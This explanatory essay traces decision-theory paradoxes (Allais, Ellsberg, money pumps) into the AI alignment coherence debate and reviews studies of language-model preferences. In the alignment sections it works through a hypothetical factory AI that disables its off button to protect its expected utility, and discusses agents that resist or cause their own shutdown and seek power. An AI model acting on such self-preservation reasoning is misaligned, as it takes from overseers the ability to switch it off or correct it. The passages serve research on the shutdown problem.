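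Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) explains, it conflicts with expected utility theory and with any other theory on which people assign probabilities to the colours and prefer the bet that is more likely to win.

### How common the patterns are

In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, 17 of 29 people made Allais's choices. Allais also described a simpler version, now called the common-ratio effect. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. Dividing each chance of winning in the first pair by four gives the second pair, so holding both preferences violates independence.

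The evidence no longer depends on small samples. In 2020, researchers asked each of 4,098 people in 19 countries the questions from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 study of risky choice, which include problems of this kind. The original results replicated for 94 percent of the items, though the effects were somewhat weaker.

However, not every such result shows a real violation. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) discusses how random error can produce the common-ratio effect even in an expected utility maximizer. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so the same amount of error reverses more choices in the second pair. This moves each person's choices closer to an even split, but it doesn't make them choose the option with lower expected utility more than half the time.

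Estimates of ambiguity aversion range from 8 to 93 percent of participants, and much depends on whether people may say they are indifferent. *Good luck, bad luck, and ambiguity aversion* (2014) cites a 1986 study by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth that allowed this. When participants stood to gain, 47 percent preferred an urn with known proportions, 19 percent preferred the ambiguous urn, and the rest were indifferent. In *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), Dembo, Kariv and colleagues tested the full set of axioms and found that expected utility fit people's choices as well when the probabilities were unknown as when they were known. But unknown probabilities left more for alternative theories to explain, and individuals differed considerably.

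Some ambiguity aversion is hard to defend on any theory. In one experiment, participants won if two balls drawn with replacement from an urn had the same colour. If half the balls are red and half are blue, the chance of winning is 50 percent. Any other mixture gives a better chance, such as 52 percent for 60 red and 40 blue. An urn with unknown proportions is therefore at least as good as the half-and-half urn, yet 45 percent of participants preferred the half-and-half urn.

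### Savage changes his choice

None of this shows how people ought to choose. Allais gave Savage a problem of this kind at a conference in Paris in 1952, and Savage made the usual choices. He later represented the gambles as a draw from numbered tickets. He reasoned that if the ticket drawn was above 11, his choice within each pair made no difference. If it was 11 or below, both pairs offered the same choice, between the smaller prize for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of the larger. He preferred the smaller prize for certain, so he switched to gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error.

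Allais thought that rationality required much less, only that people have consistent ends and use suitable means. This rules out cyclic preferences. It also rules out choosing a gamble when, for every prize level, another gamble offers a higher chance of winning at least that much. To settle anything further, he proposed observing the choices of people whom we have other reasons to consider rational.

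One can test Savage's view by checking whether other people also correct their choices. Slovic and Tversky showed people arguments against their choices, and most of those who had violated the sure-thing principle did not change their minds. Researchers later repeated this with 147 people and real payments. At first, 41 percent violated the principle, split about equally between Allais's choices and the opposite ones. The researchers then showed Savage's argument to those who had violated the principle and Allais's argument to those who had not. The rate of violations hardly changed, but 50 people now made Allais's choices and 11 made the opposite ones.

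In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a result more favourable to Savage by asking people about the principle before asking them to choose. They found that 83 percent wanted their choices to follow it, but three quarters of these people then violated it. When shown the conflict, 34 percent of the violators changed their choices and 16 percent gave up the principle. The other half didn't resolve the conflict in either of these ways, so people's considered opinions don't settle the dispute.

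A different defence of Allais's choices is that they don't violate the axioms. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing gamble 2 wins nothing when they were almost certain to win a million dollars, which is more disappointing than winning nothing in gamble 4. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) develops a similar idea for the $3,000 and $4,000 gambles, where the usual choices satisfy independence if each outcome includes what the other option would have paid.

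However, regret about the other option can't explain the choices between Allais's tickets. Ticket 1 pays a million in gamble 1 and nothing in gamble 2, and it pays a million in gamble 3 and nothing in gamble 4, so the regret is the same in both pairs. Only the disappointment differs, because it depends on what one expected to win.

To remove the disappointment, suppose the prize goes to a charity that doesn't know about the gamble, and the chooser will never learn the result. If people now choose consistently, they can say that disappointment explained their earlier choices. Anyone who still chooses gambles 1 and 4 would have to hold that it is worse for the charity to receive nothing when it had a 99 percent chance of a donation than when it had a 10 percent chance, even though nobody experiences the difference.

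### The two-penny switch

The rationalists, a community of writers centred on the forum LessWrong, are more interested in improving their own decisions than in describing how people choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, defends the axioms with that aim in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, a switch has two positions. Position A gives $1 million for certain, and position B gives a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most people prefer A. But if both chances are halved, most prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million.

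The switch starts at A. In one minute, someone will toss a coin. If it lands heads, the chooser gets nothing, and if it lands tails, the chooser plays the gamble that the switch is set to. Then:

1. Before the toss, the chooser faces the halved gambles, prefers B, and pays a penny to move the switch.
2. The coin lands tails.
3. The chooser now faces a certain million or a 90 percent chance of five, prefers A, and pays another penny to move the switch back.

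The chooser is two cents worse off than if they had left the switch alone. If the coin had landed heads, they would have lost one cent.

Yudkowsky offers a way to decide which preference to change. Suppose the first million dollars would improve your life by 1 and the next four million by x. B is better than A if 0.9(1 + x) > 1, so x must be greater than one ninth. Halving the chances halves both sides and leaves the answer the same. He therefore suggests imagining the two improvements, judging whether the second is more than a ninth as large as the first, and choosing accordingly in both cases. He grants that the feeling of certainty may be worth something, but doubts that a minute of it is worth giving up a chance at millions of dollars.

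### Paying for what one already has

A naive chooser loses both pennies because they start on the plan that looks best without asking whether they will finish it. A sophisticated chooser predicts their own later choices. They see that they would move the switch back after tails, so they would gain nothing by paying the first penny, and they leave the switch at A. They keep both pennies but end up with a 50 percent chance of $1 million, although they would have preferred a 45 percent chance of $5 million.

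A seller can exploit the sophisticated chooser too. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructs several such cases in *Money-Pump Arguments*, and one of them works with the switch. The switch starts at B, and the chooser can move it to A for free after tails. Before the toss, a seller offers to weld it in place for a penny. The chooser pays, knowing that they would otherwise move it to A. They end up with a 45 percent chance of $5 million, less a penny, when they could have had that chance for nothing by leaving the switch alone.

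Another of Gustafsson's money pumps works on both Allais's and Ellsberg's choices. In Ellsberg's case, a coin toss gives the chooser the bet on "red or yellow" if it lands heads and the bet on "black" if it lands tails. Whatever colour the ball is, exactly one side of the coin wins, so the chooser has a 50 percent chance of $100. After the toss, a seller will offer to replace "red or yellow" with "black or yellow", or "black" with "red", for two cents. The chooser would accept either offer. But each colour would still have exactly one winning side, so the chooser would have paid two cents for the same 50 percent chance. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and pays one cent before the toss to cancel the later offers, even though they could have refused those offers for nothing.

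The sophisticated chooser can answer that the payment bought useful protection from their own later choice. Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable given their preferences. But he objects to the preferences themselves, because a person whose preferences obeyed the axioms would not need the protection.

### Sticking to the plan

A resolute chooser carries out the plan they adopted at the start. With the original switch, they pay the first penny, see the coin land tails, and leave the switch at B, so they lose only one penny and get the chance they wanted before the toss. With the welded switch, they pay nothing, because they can rely on themselves to leave it alone. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this way of choosing in 1990.

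The difficulty comes just after the coin lands tails, when the chooser now prefers a certain million, can have it for a penny, and refuses. Gustafsson considers six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. If the chooser still prefers the million, all things considered, then refusing it is irrational. If making the plan changed their preferences, then they escaped exploitation only by giving up the preferences they were trying to defend. And if they care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, it is hard to see why, because the reasons for adopting it no longer apply.

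A widely read LessWrong essay of March 2026 took the opposite side. It used a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, who showed that independence follows if an agent carries out its plans and its choice at any point depends only on what is still possible. The essay argued that only the first condition is needed to avoid money pumps, so an agent can drop the second and violate independence safely. After all, people often keep commitments that have become burdensome.

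It also argued that people who maximize the long-run growth of their wealth violate independence without suffering for it. Commenters replied that when bets multiply wealth, such people maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, which is an ordinary expected utility. Others objected that resolute choice gives special importance to the moment when the agent made its plan, so two people with the same preferences and the same options after tails would choose differently because only one had made a plan before the toss.

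The essay shows that violating independence need not lead to a certain loss. But commitments are usually valuable because other people rely on them. A driver may rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller can be trusted to pay after reaching town, so a traveller who keeps such promises gets rescued. Nobody relies on the chooser to leave the switch at B. The only reason to leave it there is that the plan looked best before the toss, by a standard the chooser no longer applies to the remaining options.

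### Buchak's theory

The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may care about how a gamble's possible utilities are distributed as well as their average. In her theory, a person values a gamble by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight is the probability itself, the result is expected utility. A cautious person may instead square the probability, which gives less weight to uncertain improvements.

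With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million, Allais's gambles have these values:

| Gamble | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1² × 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| 3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| 4 | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

This gives Allais's choices because the difference between a 99 and a 100 percent chance of at least a million matters more than the difference between a 10 and an 11 percent chance. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would choose gambles 2 and 4.

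However, the weight p² does not produce the choices in Yudkowsky's example. Halving both chances divides both values by four, so their order stays the same and a person with this weight never pays to move the switch back. A weight of (p + p³)/2 produces both patterns if $5 million has a utility of 1.2. A person with that weight must choose naively, sophisticatedly or resolutely, with the drawbacks already described.

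### The maxmin rule

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a person may consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility across that set. Suppose the person thinks Ellsberg's urn could contain any number of black balls from 0 to 60, and let $100 have utility 1 and $0 utility 0.

| Bet | Worst case | Lowest expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
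| Red | any mixture | 1/3 |
| Black | no black balls | 0 |
| Red or yellow | no yellow balls | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | any mixture | 2/3 |

So the person prefers "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as Ellsberg's subjects did. The rule is extremely cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less cautious version that takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases.

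The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein objected in 2009 that such theories give strange results when people receive information. Suppose someone following the maxmin rule must choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", but will first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1, and that of black is between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so the person will choose "red or yellow".

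Before the draw, this amounts to holding the bet on "red or yellow", whose chance of winning could be as low as 1/3. Without the information, the person would have chosen "black or yellow" and had a 2/3 chance of winning. If utility is proportional to money, they would pay up to $33 not to be told. An expected utility maximizer would never pay to avoid information that affects nothing except their own choice.

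Marciano Siniscalchi replied that the person values information but also values being able to commit to "black or yellow", and sometimes values the commitment more. If they could bind themselves to that bet, they would have no reason to avoid the news. This explains the behaviour, but it is the sophisticated chooser's defence again and has the same weakness. The person pays $33 to stop themselves from later following the maxmin rule.

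## The argument that capable AI will maximize expected utility

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that people ought to satisfy the axioms. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have used them to predict how future systems will behave. Their coherence argument runs as follows:

1. Unless an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory, there are situations in which it will pursue a dominated strategy. Such a strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
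2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the preferences of sufficiently capable AI systems will fit expected utility theory.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in 2007. He claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the assumption that a system has no "vulnerabilities", by which he meant ways of losing resources without any benefit. Yudkowsky later popularized the argument, using the two-penny switch as one of his illustrations. He was impressed that so many different theorems supported expected utility and none supported its rivals.

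The conclusion worried alignment researchers because a maximizer might seek power and resist being shut down. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, and an AI that is off usually can't pursue its goal at all. Suppose an AI runs a factory. Its utility is 100 if it stays on and 20 if someone presses its off button, and it thinks these equally likely, so its expected utility is 60. If disabling the button lowers its utility by only 1, it will get 99 by doing so, so it disables the button. Its designers might try to fix this by raising the utility of shutdown, but if they raise it to 120, the AI will press the button itself. Its motive to interfere disappears only if the two outcomes have exactly the same utility, and then any news about the factory could make it prefer one of them.

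*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents a general result of this kind by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. He assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy a weakened form of independence, and that it plans by working backwards from its later choices. Such an agent will prevent or cause its own shutdown, depending on whether it expects to do better by staying on or by being off.

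Whether an AI expects to do better by avoiding shutdown depends on its utilities. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that agents tend to avoid shutdown, because most ways of rearranging an agent's utilities among the possible outcomes would lead it to do so. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this shows little about how an agent will behave with the utilities it actually has.

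### Thornley's objection

In 2023 Thornley argued that none of the "coherence theorems" cited in support of the first premise establishes it.

Some of the theorems cited for this argument are representation theorems, such as those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker. They imply that an agent with incomplete preferences does not maximize expected utility. They do not imply that the agent will lose anything, because the theorems do not involve losses.

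Others are Dutch book theorems, like de Finetti's and Ramsey's result about bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose an agent thinks a coin has a 60 percent probability of landing heads and a 70 percent probability of landing tails. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands heads, and 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it lands tails. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent has paid $1.30 for $1. This is a good reason to have probabilities that add up to 1. But Dutch books constrain only an agent's beliefs, so an agent can give heads and tails 50 percent each and still have cyclic preferences between fruits.

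The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, comes closest to what the argument needs. It concerns policies, which are rules for choosing an act in response to what one observes. Take two possible states and three policies:

| Policy | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 4 | 4 |

Tossing a coin to choose between X and Y gives an expected utility of 5 in each state, so the coin toss dominates Z. No expected utility maximizer would choose Z either, because whatever the probabilities of the states, either X or Y has an expected utility of at least 5. If Z instead gave 6 in each state, no mixture of X and Y would dominate it, and it would be the best policy for an agent that thinks the states equally likely. Wald's theorem is that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility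 for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states.

This does derive probabilities from the avoidance of dominated strategies. But it takes the utilities in the table as given, and an agent has such utilities only if its preferences are complete and transitive. So the theorem doesn't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

One alignment researcher replied that Thornley was criticizing a loose summary, since nobody lists every assumption when describing a theorem in plain English. The researcher added that it is easy to prove that an agent has no cycles in its preferences if it cannot be money-pumped. Thornley answered that having no cycles is weaker than the transitivity the theorems require, and that completeness still needs an argument. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness.

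### A money pump for completeness

Preferences are incomplete when they contain a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that persists when one of them is slightly improved. In Thornley's example, someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. By contrast, someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will prefer whichever pile gains an extra dollar.

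The agent starts with the egg and the dollar (A). It prefers A to the egg alone (A−), and it has a gap between the album (B) and each of A and A−.

1. A trader offers B in exchange for A. The agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A to B.
2. The trader offers A− in exchange for B. The agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer B to A−.

The agent now has the egg without the dollar, when it could have kept both. But its preferences permitted these trades without requiring them. Thornley therefore suggests that the agent adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent keeps the album when the trader offers A−, because A− is worse than A, which it has already given up.

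The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee its later options. If everything it could get by trading were worse than A, it would have foreseen this and kept A. So at least one later option is not worse than A. Because the agent's preferences are transitive, anything it prefers to that option is not worse than A either, so the policy never forces it to choose a worse option over a better one.

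An agent with this policy has no fixed ranking of A− and B. It will refuse to swap B for A− if it earlier had the chance to choose A, but otherwise it may swap. Only a utility function over entire histories would represent the agent as a maximizer, and such a function can fit any behaviour.

The assumption of foresight also matters for transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. If it is offered a free choice between A and C, it may take C, then pay a cent to swap C for B and another cent to swap B for A. If it had foreseen these trades, it would have taken A at the start. Thornley has since become less sure that we can assume such foresight when predicting how AI systems will behave, so there may be some reason to expect their preferences to be transitive.

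Yudkowsky replied that if an agent has no preference between two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump, and the agent won't object. Thornley's policy is designed to block this. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future, avoids dominated strategies and is not a maximizer. Requiring the agent to steer the future rules out trivial cases such as a rock, which avoids dominated strategies only because it doesn't want anything. Thornley answered that the agent could be arbitrarily powerful, so long as its options included A, A− and B with a preferential gap in the right place. Another commenter thought such an agent would hardly differ from a maximizer. Thornley agreed about an agent with a single gap, but pointed out that an agent may have many.

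### Sharing a pizza

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to fill them. They imagine an agent made up of two people who share a pizza. Traders offer the pair other pizzas at random, and each of them can veto a trade. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
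| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too. The pair has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose David and John would end up with mushroom 30 percent of the time, anchovy 30 percent and pepperoni 40 percent. Before trading starts, they sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities to shift 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. The chances become 20 percent mushroom, 30 percent anchovy and 50 percent pepperoni. David's expected utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1, and John's from 2.1 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind will tend to commit itself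 to more complete preferences, until it maximizes expected utility.

They present this as an informal argument and name several weaknesses. The argument assumes that David and John agree about which trades are likely. It also assumes that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. When trading, each vetoes any pizza he likes less than the current one, even if accepting it could lead to a better one later.

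Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, shows that this last assumption is essential. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, rules out any that are worse than another available plan, and picks any of the rest. At later choices, it does not switch to anything worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. Even without a contract, this agent could accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni. Petersen proves that it avoids dominated strategies even under uncertainty, and that versions of the result hold for naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers.

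Petersen argues that such an agent's preferences remain incomplete in practice. Consider a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it was still free to choose the water. If the agent later meets options it had never thought of, its past choices can fill some of the gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proves that this process has a limit and always leaves some gaps.

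These proofs refute the claim that avoiding dominated strategies requires complete preferences. They don't show that an AI company's training methods would produce an agent with incomplete preferences, or one that follows Petersen's rule.

### Gaps and the off switch

Thornley hopes to make AI systems safe to switch off by giving them a gap in their preferences between outcomes in which someone presses the shutdown button and outcomes in which nobody does. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines the shutdown problem as designing an AI that turns off on command, does not try to block or force the command, and otherwise pursues its objectives effectively.

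The factory AI loses 1 by disabling the button. If nobody was going to press it, the AI gets 99 instead of 100, which it considers worse. If someone was going to press it, the AI gets 99 with the button unpressed instead of 20 with the button pressed, and it has no preference between these. So it has a reason not to disable the button, and none to disable it. It can still care about doing good work whether or not the button is pressed.

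This gives less protection when interference requires no resources, because an AI with no preference either way might disable the button arbitrarily. The protection would also fail if Wentworth and Lorell were right, since an AI that filled the gaps in its preferences would acquire a preference about the button.

### Pressure towards coherence

Bales also rejects the first premise because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but will not give up B for any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a risk of one in a billion. That may be odd, but the agent gets something it wants for the penny, so it is not certain to lose. An AI that considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad might behave this way.

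Bales also doubts the second premise, because the drawbacks of making an AI immune to money pumps may outweigh the benefits. An exploiter would have to know the AI's preferences and control the goods it wants. Someone in that position could often exploit an expected utility maximizer too, through fraud, threats or better information. Successful organizations also tolerate cyclic preferences. Suppose a board has three members who rank three plans from best to worst. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board will vote for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, yet many companies let their boards decide by majority vote.

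Making an AI maximize expected utility takes effort that could have gone into making it better at something else, such as understanding financial markets. It also takes computation, and exact maximization is intractable when the states are described in fine detail. And an AI with cyclic preferences may not want to build a successor without them. If the AI prefers C to A and the successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to replace C with A, a change that the AI considers harmful. Bales expects AI systems to be pushed only part of the way towards expected utility maximization, mostly in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger.

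Grace (2021) defends a similar claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Grace argues that an incoherent agent has an incentive to reform itself, that its makers have an incentive to improve it, and that it may lose out to coherent competitors. Grace also answers the objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Suppose a digital assistant agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for what originally cost $5. An observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence. But if it actually wants good memberships and low prices, and weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change, and the change will affect what it does next.

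Grace expects such changes to make an agent better at pursuing roughly the goals it already had, but does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and many still make Allais's choices.

### Measurements on language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for this trend in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, then found the utilities that best fit the answers. Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas random answers would produce cycles in 25 percent.

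The researchers also asked models about lotteries, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of nothing. They compared the utility that a model's choices implied for each lottery with the average utility of its prizes, and the difference was smaller for larger models. This was also true when models had to judge the probabilities themselves, such as when they compared a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility just over 60 percent of the time.

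This is evidence that larger models state preferences that come closer to fitting expected utility, though these may differ from how the models act when given a task. It is weak evidence about completeness. The researchers treated more decisive answers as a sign of complete preferences, but a forced choice between "A" and "B" leaves no way to report a gap in preferences. An even split between two outcomes could mean a gap, indifference, or a habit of always choosing the first option. Detecting a gap would require improving one outcome slightly and checking whether the split persisted.

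Choosing by position is common. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and seven open models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. They had to answer without reasoning first. When the two investments were identical, most models strongly favoured one position, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet chose the same position almost every time.

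After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster found that every model favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk. They also tested whether a model that ranked investment A above B, and B above C, ranked A above C. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86 percent of the time and the other models at least 95 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. However, adding a third investment worse than the original two often changed how strongly a model favoured one of them.

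*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms on several families of models, and found that models complied more when they could reason before answering. It examined one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. This model chose a gamble over a sure payment almost exactly when the gamble had the higher average payoff. But it also strongly preferred a known 50 percent chance of winning to an unknown one, much like Ellsberg's subjects. And when prompted to be mildly afraid, models refused every gamble. A model can therefore have fairly coherent preferences under one prompt and quite different ones under another, so a utility function fitted to its choices under the first prompt will not predict its choices under the second.

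*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) found that models' errors became more random the longer they reasoned. This is compatible with reasoning making preferences more consistent, because the paper measured something else. It defined incoherence as the share of a model's error that varies between attempts at the same task (variance) rather than staying the same (bias). An agent with cyclic preferences violates transitivity but has no variance if it always chooses according to them, and random slips in arithmetic can give an agent a lot of variance even if it is trying to maximize a fixed utility function.

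Because this measure is a share, it can rise while a model improves. If bias contributes 8 units of error and variance 2, incoherence is 20 percent. If both then fall to 1, incoherence rises to 50 percent. Critics also objected to drawing conclusions about the goals of future AI systems from mistakes on difficult tasks. A model that guesses at a hard physics question may still pursue a goal steadily when it knows how to achieve it.
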